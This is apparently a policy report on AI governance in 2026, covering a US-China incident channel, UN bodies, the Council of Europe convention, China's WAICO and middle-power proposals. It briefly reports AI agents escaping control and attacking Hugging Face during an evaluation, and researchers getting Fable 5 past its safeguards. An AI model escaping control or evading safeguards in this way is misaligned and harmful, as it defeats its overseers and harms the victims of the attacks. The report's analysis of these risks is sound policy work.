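5. **Follow-up.** The sender should report when the incident is over and explain its cause. The receiver needs some means of checking the explanation, since a government that had launched a deliberate attack could also call it an escaped test.

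The announcements leave nearly all of this open. Bessent has described the trigger only as a "serious" incident or one that could threaten national security. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes, public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments' brief September announcements also give no method of authentication. Officials may have settled some of these points in private, but companies would need to know at least the trigger to report in time.

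The channel also depends on companies, because in this example the laboratory would know about the escape first. No American federal law would require it to tell the federal government, and California's law requires a report only to the state. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key missing element.

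Open-weight models make it harder to define what should trigger a warning. Bessent said that either side should be able to warn the other about incidents involving its own models. But anyone can run Kimi K3 on their own computers, where neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can see what it does. If a gang in a third country used it to attack an American hospital, Beijing would probably learn of the attack from the news. For such models, the government that detects an attack may have to send the warning, wherever the developer is based.

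### What military hotlines suggest

Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The line that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 was a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, the Americans had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's long messages. Written text gave translators time to work and left less room for misunderstanding than a conversation. Each country supplied the other with encryption tapes through its embassy so that messages could be authenticated, and operators sent regular test messages. The two governments first used the line in earnest during the Middle East war of 1967.

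The direct lines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary, although the equipment worked. His ministry said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

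American officials tend to think a hotline matters most when relations are bad, while Beijing has often treated contact as something the other side has to earn. A channel for AI incidents would be more reliable if answering it did not require a political decision. A duty officer could then acknowledge a technical warning and pass it to the company under attack even while the two foreign ministries were refusing to speak.

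Nuclear accidents are a closer parallel than nuclear war. The Soviet Union did not admit to the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross a border and affect their safety. It lists what the warning should contain, including the time, the place, the likely cause and the data needed to predict the spread. The United States and China both joined the convention, but their AI channel has no comparable list yet.

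Moscow could not hide Chernobyl for long because its neighbours could measure the fallout. A government can more easily keep quiet about an escaped AI agent, because the victim of an attack by such an agent may never find out where it came from. An incident channel would therefore work better if investigators in both countries got better at tracing these attacks, since a government that expects to be found out has more reason to call first.

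### Mistrust, theft and unanswered calls

Sceptics doubt that either side would send an honest warning. A government would have to admit that one of its leading companies had lost control of a model, and tell its main rival where the weakness was. It might also fear that the rival would use the admission to demand compensation or embarrass it in public.

A dispute over theft makes agreement harder. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The method, distillation, involves sending a model large numbers of questions and using its answers to train another. China called the accusation "groundless". If the accusation is true, American companies have a reason to tell Chinese officials as little as possible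 about their models. The copying would also weaken the American case for restraint, because a lead gives American companies little extra time for safety work if rivals can copy their models cheaply.

A crisis over Taiwan could interrupt any AI talks between the two countries. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that America had to handle Taiwan correctly to avoid serious upheaval in the relationship. Beijing closed military channels in 2022 and might well close an AI channel in the next crisis, when an unexplained cyberattack would be most likely to cause a war.

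Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy answered the first objection by telling Lim and Kok that a notification system does not require strategic trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. That seems right for accidents that have already spread abroad, because the affected country will notice the damage anyway, and the country responsible has more to lose from being taken for an attacker than from admitting a mistake. The argument is less convincing for a near miss inside a laboratory, which the other side would never discover. A realistic channel would begin with accidents that have already crossed borders.

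The September talks also show that accusations of theft need not stop the two governments from talking. Bessent met He 12 days after the American agencies made their accusations. The heads of the companies involved want some form of warning system too. At the Security Council, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a global alert system, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

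Rivals have managed shared dangers before. After a series of collisions and near misses at sea, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on rules for how their warships and aircraft should behave near each other. Their navies kept competing and following each other around the oceans, but an accident was less likely to start a fight. Harjani expects that an AI channel would do little to reduce competition between American and Chinese companies. He is probably right, but the 1972 agreement didn't reduce competition either, and it was still useful.

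That precedent gives less support to hopes for a larger deal, such as the halt to superintelligence led by the two powers that some campaigners propose. The naval agreement succeeded partly because it was precise. Captains knew which signals to use and which manoeuvres to avoid, and officers from both navies met every year to review what had gone wrong. The AI understandings of 2026 are not yet nearly as precise. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. There they could make the incident channel more credible by naming the two offices that will answer it and having them exchange a test message, which would not require them to resolve anything about chips, theft or Taiwan.

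## Can the UN, a treaty or China's new organisation include everyone?

The talks between the United States and China leave out the other 191 members of the United Nations, any of which could suffer from an AI accident in either country. Those countries can work through the UN, which includes them all but can only advise. They can also turn to a treaty by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, or to an organisation that China founded in Shanghai in July 2026.

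### The United Nations

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set up an advisory body on AI in October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit. Its 39 members included the Chinese scientist Yi Zeng and executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They served in a personal capacity, so their decisions did not bind any government or company.

Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration and the G7's work. The G7 countries had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, reported that over 100 countries still lacked a meaningful voice in AI governance.

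The advisory body proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a framework for training data and a small AI office inside the UN. It also discussed an agency with power to monitor and enforce limits on AI, but decided not to recommend one yet. In September 2024 governments agreed to create the panel and the dialogue as part of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding plan for digital cooperation. The Biden administration joined the consensus.

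#### Two resolutions, one from each power

The General Assembly passed two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the first, in March, and China was among the more than 120 countries that co-sponsored it. The resolution encourages governments to make sure AI systems are tested before use, and asks them not to use systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

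China led the second resolution, in July, with American support. It calls on richer countries to help poorer ones build AI skills and infrastructure. It also calls for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, a phrase that Beijing can quote against American chip controls. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) points out that the resolution also ties AI to national sovereignty.

Each power could back the other's resolution at little risk because neither is binding. Both leave out military AI, which the Assembly addressed in a separate resolution that December, and neither mentions biological weapons or loss of control.

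#### The scientific panel

The panel has 40 members. Under the resolution that created it in August 2025, the secretary-general invites applications and proposes a list, and the General Assembly appoints the members for three years. No more than two can share a nationality, so the two countries that train nearly all frontier models can fill at most four seats. The panel reviews existing research on non-military AI and writes a yearly report, which should be relevant to policy without prescribing any.

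The American position had changed by the time the General Assembly voted on the list of panel members in February 2026. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

The panel's preliminary report was ready for the first Global Dialogue that July. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the panel warned that there was no robust way to evaluate autonomous AI agents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the same month. The panel's report also covers bias, sexual deepfakes and the environmental cost of data centres, and it counts more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, most of them voluntary. The International AI Safety Report concentrates more on severe risks, but the UN panel reports to every member state, including those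 that Britain did not invite to Bletchley.

#### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN convened all 193 members for the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Companies, academics and campaigners also took part. The main proposal from the meeting was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives and help them use compatible methods without creating a global regulator.

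Costa Rica suggested the most practical version, "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Governments would agree on shared terms, comparable categories of risk, consistent documentation, incident reports that others can use, and tests in several languages. Without such an agreement, governments cannot easily compare their incident reports or test results. Chatham House acknowledges that the approach cannot bind the United States or China. No treaty is under discussion at the UN either, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law.

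#### The American objection

Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, had already told the New Delhi summit in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He objected to "bureaucracies and centralised control". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents national sovereignty over AI as the alternative.

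Neither the UN's panel nor its Dialogue can control anything, so opposing them spares American companies no burden and leaves more of the drafting to others. There is still a case for Washington's opposition, because each country has one vote in the General Assembly. Governments with no AI industry can easily outvote those that have one, and governments that censor their citizens can help write rules on content.

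Trump has been less absolute about the UN than Kratsios. In September 2025 he told the General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and that he hoped the UN could play "a constructive role", according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. The convention has no inspectorate, so a working system would fill a serious gap, but it would not monitor AI itself.

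### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is separate from the EU, and its members include Britain, Turkey and Ukraine. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI, opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Universal membership was never the aim, since the preamble refers to extending cooperation to other states "that share the same values".

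The convention covers the use of AI by public authorities and by companies that act for them. A government that joins has to:

- assess and reduce the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life
- make sure that people know when they are dealing with AI, where appropriate
- give anyone whose rights suffer a way to complain, and enough information to do so
- set up effective oversight of compliance
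- consider a moratorium or ban on uses that it judges incompatible with human rights

The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

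The convention is also less strict about private companies. Suppose a welfare office and a private lender use the same software to reject applicants. The convention's rules apply in full to the welfare office. For the lender, the government can either apply those rules or take "other appropriate measures", as long as it declares which it has chosen. Existing consumer law might be enough to meet the second option.

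The United States had pressed for this latitude during the negotiations, and the Biden administration signed on the first day, as did the EU, Britain and Israel. Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed in 2025. But signing only indicates an intention to join. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. Magliveras reports that by August 2026 fewer than half of the eligible states had signed and none had ratified.

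In June 2025 the European Commission asked EU governments to approve the EU's membership of the convention (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). The EU's ratification would count towards the five the convention needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not one. The United States looks unlikely to ratify while Trump is president, so the negotiators may have weakened the rules on companies to win its signature without gaining its ratification. China took no part in the negotiations and could join only by invitation, once the convention is in force.

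Even if all its signatories ratified, the convention would do little about frontier risk. It has no compute threshold and mentions neither biological weapons nor loss of control. Its requirements are weakest for private companies and for systems not yet released. The danger is greatest there, because private companies build the frontier models and some of the worst failures can happen before release. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, resulted from a private company's own evaluation. A lawyer could argue that the research exemption does not cover a test that can harm outsiders, but the government would still decide what to require of the company.

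The convention would allow a government to use the duty to assess risks as the basis for a strict law on frontier developers, but it would not oblige neighbouring countries to do the same.

### China's action plan and organisation

Premier Li Qiang presented the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Foreign Ministry, 2025) in Shanghai in July 2025. It turned the principles of Xi's 2023 initiative into 13 points on subjects such as computing infrastructure, data, energy use and safety. The plan calls AI an "international public good". On safety, it recommends that governments assess risks promptly, make AI easier to interpret and trace, and share good practice. The plan is not binding, and it describes the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI.

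At the same conference Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement a year later, on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its headquarters in Shanghai.

#### What the charter allows

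According to Magliveras's article-by-article account of the agreement, the organisation deals only with civilian AI. Its purposes include widening access to AI and responding jointly to "AI risks, challenges and impacts". It is supposed to train people, encourage open-source development, match members that need AI services with members that supply them, and align national strategies, rules and technical standards.

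The agreement creates two organs, a secretariat and a council in which every member has a seat. The council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough. With 38 members, the quorum is 26, and if only 26 attended and all of them voted, 18 could carry a decision. Xi's 2023 initiative called for decisions by consensus, but under these rules no single government, including China's, can block a decision.

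The agreement takes effect once three countries ratify it. If only three did, two members could meet and decide for all three, and Magliveras warns that the organisation would then be little more than a bilateral arrangement. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first member to do so, so two more ratifications were still needed.

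Members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. The council can also accept money from companies and individuals, provided the money does not distort the organisation's work. If the council judged that condition met, a Chinese AI developer could help pay for the body that coordinates standards for its products.

WAICO's functions include coordinating standards, but not monitoring compliance, testing models, inspecting data centres or punishing members that break rules. Magliveras thinks the organisation could one day adopt binding principles. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law, had proposed a far stronger WAICO, inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance.

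#### Did 28 countries join?

Asia Times (2026), summarising Chinese state media and commentators, reported that China had "forged AI partnerships with 28 nations" at the Shanghai conference on 17 July. That number is right only if it excludes China, which Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) counts among the 29 signatories. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists 28 others: Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries.

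The countries signed on 16 July, the day before the conference opened. They signed one agreement to found an organisation, not 28 separate deals to build or buy AI, so "partnerships" is also a loose word for it.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By September there were 38 members, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Georgia had already signed the Council of Europe's convention, so at least one government sees no need to choose between the two.

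#### Access or influence?

China presents the organisation as a way for poorer countries to catch up. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) called the organisation an answer to "the call of the Global South", meaning the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. He promised these countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI centres run with regional bodies such as the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Guterres, who attended the signing, told the conference that "Every nation needs a seat at the table".

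The need is real, but the offer of 5,000 places over five years is small. Shared among some 130 developing countries, it comes to about eight places a year for each. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová thinks the organisation mostly brings together activities China was already carrying out with individual countries.

Others see the new organisation as a bid for influence. Basu expects China to build agreement among members in Shanghai and then coordinate their positions at the UN. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 told CEIAS that institutions also shape norms by training officials and setting technical standards, so China would gain influence even if the organisation never replaced an existing one. Kendra Schaefer, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, calls the organisation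 a "pathway for pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack", the combination of chips, models and services that a country's AI runs on.

The market part of this argument has the better evidence so far. Moonshot released Kimi K3 just before the conference, and users have downloaded Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models nearly a billion times, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). A ministry that builds its services on a Chinese model will probably prefer standards that the model already meets. It may also import Chinese censorship. Basu warns that a model could suppress content on the right to protest wherever it runs.

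There is less evidence on norms. Basu, writing two months before the signing, found that developing countries used Chinese AI without endorsing Beijing's wider programme, and that many also wanted human rights safeguards. Joining an organisation is stronger evidence of support than attending a seminar, but this one has not yet adopted any standards for countries to accept or reject.

Beijing could also weaken its own offer by restricting foreign access to Chinese models. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. But Chinese laboratory leaders reported no pressure to close them, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

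China can widen access to AI and gain influence at the same time, because a country that trains foreign officials usually gains their goodwill and often their business. A fair test of Beijing's account would be whether the centres teach people to run and check models from any country, and whether members can publish unfavourable results about Chinese ones. Studies cited by Blablová for CEIAS give a reason to want such checks, because they found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. Blablová suggests that China's new organisation could do some good by encouraging stricter tests.

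Washington has been slow to make a rival offer. The Next Web reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI, warning them against "duplicative initiatives". The letter did not name China or its organisation, and it had not been sent at the time of the report. Such a warning is unlikely to persuade a government that mainly wants computers and training.

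### Does broad membership cost substance?

| Route | Who takes part | Legal force | Closest it comes to severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue | All 193 UN members can take part | None | A warning that nobody has a robust way to evaluate autonomous agents |
| Council of Europe convention | Signatories include the United States, the EU and Britain, but not China | Binding after five ratifications | A general duty to assess risks |
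| China's organisation | 38 countries, including China and Russia but not the United States or Britain | A treaty that needs three ratifications, with no means of enforcement | A stated purpose of addressing AI risks together |
| Shanghai chair's statement, July 2026 | Officials and experts from over 100 countries and organisations attended | None | Threats from frontier models to power, finance and transport |

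The Council of Europe's convention has the most selective membership of the three routes, but it contains less on severe risks than the statement from the Shanghai conference, where over 100 countries and organisations were represented. This suggests that breadth is not the main obstacle. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) urges the leading AI companies to develop models prudently and equip them with guardrails. It also calls for clear limits on what AI agents may decide, and for global emergency arrangements in case terrorists or criminal groups misuse AI. The New Delhi declaration contains none of these proposals.

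A chair's statement is easier to write than a declaration, however, because the host does not need every guest to agree to each line. The Shanghai text is therefore better evidence of what China will endorse than of what its guests will. In his speech there, Xi also spoke of the need to "forestall loss of control", which Rebecca Arcesati, in DigiChina, identifies as his first known mention of that risk in connection with AI. She doubts that he means exactly what Western safety researchers mean, since "control" in Chinese policy can also be political. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a modest but real change. She attributes it to the progress of Chinese models, because a country close to the frontier has more reason to think about what its own systems might do.

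Broad membership limits an agreement when every government must consent, because the text can go no further than the most reluctant one will allow. As a result, the UN bodies have mandates that exclude military AI and policy advice. But an institution's purpose matters at least as much as its size. Neither the Council of Europe, which set out to protect human rights, nor China, which set out to spread access to AI, built its institution to stop a dangerous model.

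*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a treaty that would start with catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Framework conventions usually begin with general aims and leave the hard limits to later protocols. The best precedent is the effort to protect the ozone layer. Governments adopted a vague convention in 1985 and a protocol with binding cuts in 1987. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed the protocol at first, but they included the main producers of the harmful chemicals. Restrictions on trade with countries that had not joined, and later a fund for poorer countries, then brought in everyone else.

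The ozone treaties suggest that a treaty can be both universal and strict if the countries that cause most of the danger accept limits early. For AI, those countries are the United States and China, and other members can't make up for their absence, however many join. Chemical companies also had substitutes to sell, but an AI developer that gives up a more capable model has no obvious substitute.

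Other countries can do useful work without waiting for the United States and China. *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), which draws on 714 policy documents from the UN and three other international organisations, recommends cooperation in specific fields over a comprehensive agreement on principles. Incident reporting would be a good first choice. An escaped AI agent can attack a bank in Nairobi as easily as one in New York, and Kenya's government could adopt a common reporting form with its neighbours now, even if the United States opposes global governance.

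## What influence can middle powers have over AI safety?

Middle powers like Canada, Germany and Japan can influence what an American or Chinese laboratory builds next only if they have something that the laboratories or their governments want, such as customers, equipment or expertise. A common form for reporting incidents would not give them that influence. In June 2026 these countries learned how much they depended on Washington.

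### The American export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Selected organisations that defend computer systems received Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

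The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Goes on public release | Goes to selected partners |
| 12 June | Washington imposes controls; Anthropic suspends access for everyone | The same |
| 26 June | Still suspended | Washington clears it for selected American organisations |
| 30 June | Washington lifts the controls | The same |
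| 1 July | Returns worldwide | Returns to approved users; talks continue about foreign partners |

The controls lasted 18 days, and the public, including Americans, went about 19 days without Fable 5. Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. Over 100 American companies and federal agencies got it back first, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The EU secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 1 July the European Commission was still negotiating, though it had access to an OpenAI cyber model in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Techzine reported that some organisations could still use an earlier version,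 Mythos Preview, despite the ban.

The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to find software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic then tested several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it is right, the controls cut allies off from an American model without denying anyone the ability that had prompted them.

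European politicians from Gabriel Attal in France to Geert Wilders in the Netherlands responded to the restrictions by calling for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter against the restrictions. There is no public evidence that these protests changed the decision. According to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026), officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique in the Amazon report.

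The Commerce Department can withdraw access again. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 model to a few approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). *Dependence Day?*, from France's Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, suggests that advanced AI may be turning from a commodity into a scarce resource that a handful of actors control. Only the newest models were scarce, however, because older American models and open Chinese ones remained available throughout. A hospital can manage with last year's chatbot, but a team repairing its software needs a model at least as good as the one an attacker uses.

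### What middle powers have to bargain with

A country that convenes a summit can choose the guests and write the first draft of the joint statement, as Britain did at Bletchley. Canada went further in October 1996, when its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in 1997 to sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines. 122 countries did so that December. Canada had moved the negotiations outside the UN's disarmament talks, where any government could block a decision. But the United States, China and Russia never joined, and five members that border Russia have left the treaty since 2025. A landmine ban still does some good without the great powers, because fewer mines are laid each time an army gives them up. A ban on dangerous AI would do much less, since one laboratory outside it could endanger every member.

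A country with technical expertise can offer developers direct help. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had several teams, including Britain's AI Security Institute, spend thousands of hours in total trying to get past its safeguards. Such testing can help developers fix faults before the public uses a model, and it gives the testers' government early knowledge of upcoming models. But it does not give that government a say in who may use them. British users lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, although British testers had helped examine it.

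A country with many customers can set conditions for companies that want to sell there. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned about four weeks later with an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data. The case concerned privacy rather than AI safety in the sense used here, but it shows that a single regulator can get a leading developer to change its product if the change costs the developer little.

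The EU's AI Act applies the same pressure to frontier models. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), finds that the "Brussels Effect", in which other countries follow EU standards, has yet to appear in AI. Many countries that were likely to follow the EU have instead given up on strict rules or turned to Washington and Beijing. Market access also matters only to a company that wants to sell its model, and a laboratory could lose control of a system it uses only for its own research.

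Control of a step in the chip supply chain is, in theory, the strongest source of influence middle powers have. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Dutch government can decide who gets them by granting or refusing export licences. It has kept them out of China since 2019. But it did so under American pressure, so this is poor evidence that the Netherlands could use the same power against the United States. Brookings notes that American rules also cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. It advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to use their position in the supply chain as a weapon, because Washington could retaliate by restricting the processors they buy. Withholding equipment would also take effect slowly, since chips already in data centres would keep running.

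Middle powers that act together are harder to replace or punish than any one of them alone, but somebody has to be responsible for the result. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a project for a shared European cloud. Airbus had a company, capital and customers with binding orders, while Gaia-X had a standards association and little money. Gaia-X never produced a competitor to the big American cloud companies.

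Washington may object to joint action by middle powers even when China isn't involved. The State Department's draft letter against "duplicative initiatives" said that signing Pax Silica, the American supply-chain alliance, committed a country to staying out of conflicting groups. Brookings reads the wording as broad enough to cover an independent project by America's allies. The EU, Japan and South Korea have all signed Pax Silica.

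### The "Vassal's Wager" and a coalition against superintelligence

A middle power can also accept its dependence and stay close to one superpower. Advocates of a rival plan call this the "Vassal's Wager". It succeeds only if the chosen superpower wins the race to superintelligence, keeps control of what it builds, and still respects its ally's sovereignty when it no longer needs allies. If each condition had a 70% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the chance of all three would be about 34%.

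The wager has some appeal because it requires little now and may bring early access to models. At the G7 summit in June 2026, governments discussed a scheme for "trusted partners". Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that such partners should be included in the process so that countries apply similar standards instead of having controls imposed on them. An ally inside such a scheme might at least hear of a dangerous model early.

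The rival plan is a coalition of middle powers that would try to stop anyone from building superintelligence, without waiting for either superpower to agree. It would work as follows:

1. Members accept a system of verification that keeps them from developing superintelligence themselves.
2. They stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the coalition and restrict imports of AI services from them.
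3. If an outsider's research becomes more dangerous, all members raise the penalties together, from targeted sanctions to a complete economic break. They agree on the triggers in advance.
4. In the most extreme cases, members may treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.
5. As the coalition grows, staying outside becomes more expensive. Eventually one superpower joins because doing so would isolate the other.

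The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. America's rich allies would find the population condition much harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea produce more than a quarter of the world's output but have only about 9% of its people. They would need India to join, or several countries the size of Indonesia and Nigeria. The New Delhi declaration suggests that India would be hard to persuade.

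This plan is meant to make the penalties for racing outweigh the gains, which talk cannot do in a prisoner's dilemma. A government that expected superintelligence to give it a permanent lead would value that gain very highly. The plan acknowledges that even full economic isolation might fail in that case, and so it calls for governments to start early.

The proposal's weakest premise is that members would hold together under pressure. Washington could offer Canada a better trade deal and threaten South Korea's security guarantee, without punishing the whole coalition, until each government decided that leaving first was safest. Its proponents have replied that heavy penalties for defectors might help, but that members would ultimately need a deep shared belief in the danger. The self-defence clause is also a problem, because the most likely targets have nuclear weapons. A threat to attack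 them is hard to believe, and carrying it out could cause the great-power war that the coalition hopes to prevent.

### A deal led by Washington and Beijing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to cause human extinction, would start a halt to AI development with the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats the chance of extinction, which many experts put at around 10%, as intolerable. It argues that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The paper concludes that a halt has to be global, and that only these two countries together have the influence to achieve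 one.

The draft agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek's V3, from 2024, was above the upper limit, so nobody could train another model on that scale. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, because these could let developers make more dangerous models without using more computing power.

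Under MIRI's proposed agreement, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council. Other countries could join the agreement in return for security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, or under threat of sanctions. The council might later admit states with particular leverage over AI development, possibly including the Netherlands. Middle powers would have little say at the start, but would avoid a confrontation with both superpowers. The coalition plan is compatible with MIRI's. It aims to pressure countries into the kind of verification MIRI proposes, and the two plans differ mainly over who moves first.

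MIRI's plan depends on both superpowers fearing superintelligence more than they fear each other, and MIRI admits that the political will does not yet exist. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) responds that rivals have often joined forces against a greater threat. Churchill, a committed anti-communist, allied Britain with the Soviet Union, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. But in both cases the enemy had already attacked. MIRI concedes that the danger from AI is less clear and does not come from a hostile state, but hopes it will become clear enough in time.

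The history of atomic energy is less encouraging. After 1945 the United States offered to put its bombs under international control, but wanted inspections in place before it gave them up, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that plans for an international AI agency or monopoly face some of the same obstacles. It recommends a much smaller first step, bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. Middle powers could help arrange this, since they belong to several of those forums.

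### Pooling deployment and infrastructure

Some proposals would leave frontier AI development to the superpowers and try to make depending on them less dangerous. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, by three guest contributors to the London defence think tank, argues that most hospitals, factories and shipyards need a good model that works reliably in their own systems, not the very best one. Britain and Canada lack the scale to achieve this separately, so the paper proposes a partnership to fund military AI projects, buy and test systems together, run joint war games and exchange staff. Other allies could join later.

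Brookings has proposed a larger plan with a similar aim. Europe, Japan and South Korea would share computing power and major training runs, and each country would build its own applications on top, concentrating on power grids, hospitals, railways and other systems where buyers care who controls the technology. Countries would get access in proportion to their contributions, and big decisions would require a supermajority, so no single member could block them.

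Money is an obvious weakness. Brookings estimates that a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could supply tens of billions. It argues that governments could also use their purchasing budgets. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, and promising a share of that to joint projects would give companies revenue they could borrow against.

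Even with enough money, the partners would rely on American hardware. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings wants as the starting point, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Stockpiles, several suppliers and backup open-weight models would reduce the damage from a sudden cut-off but would not end the dependence.

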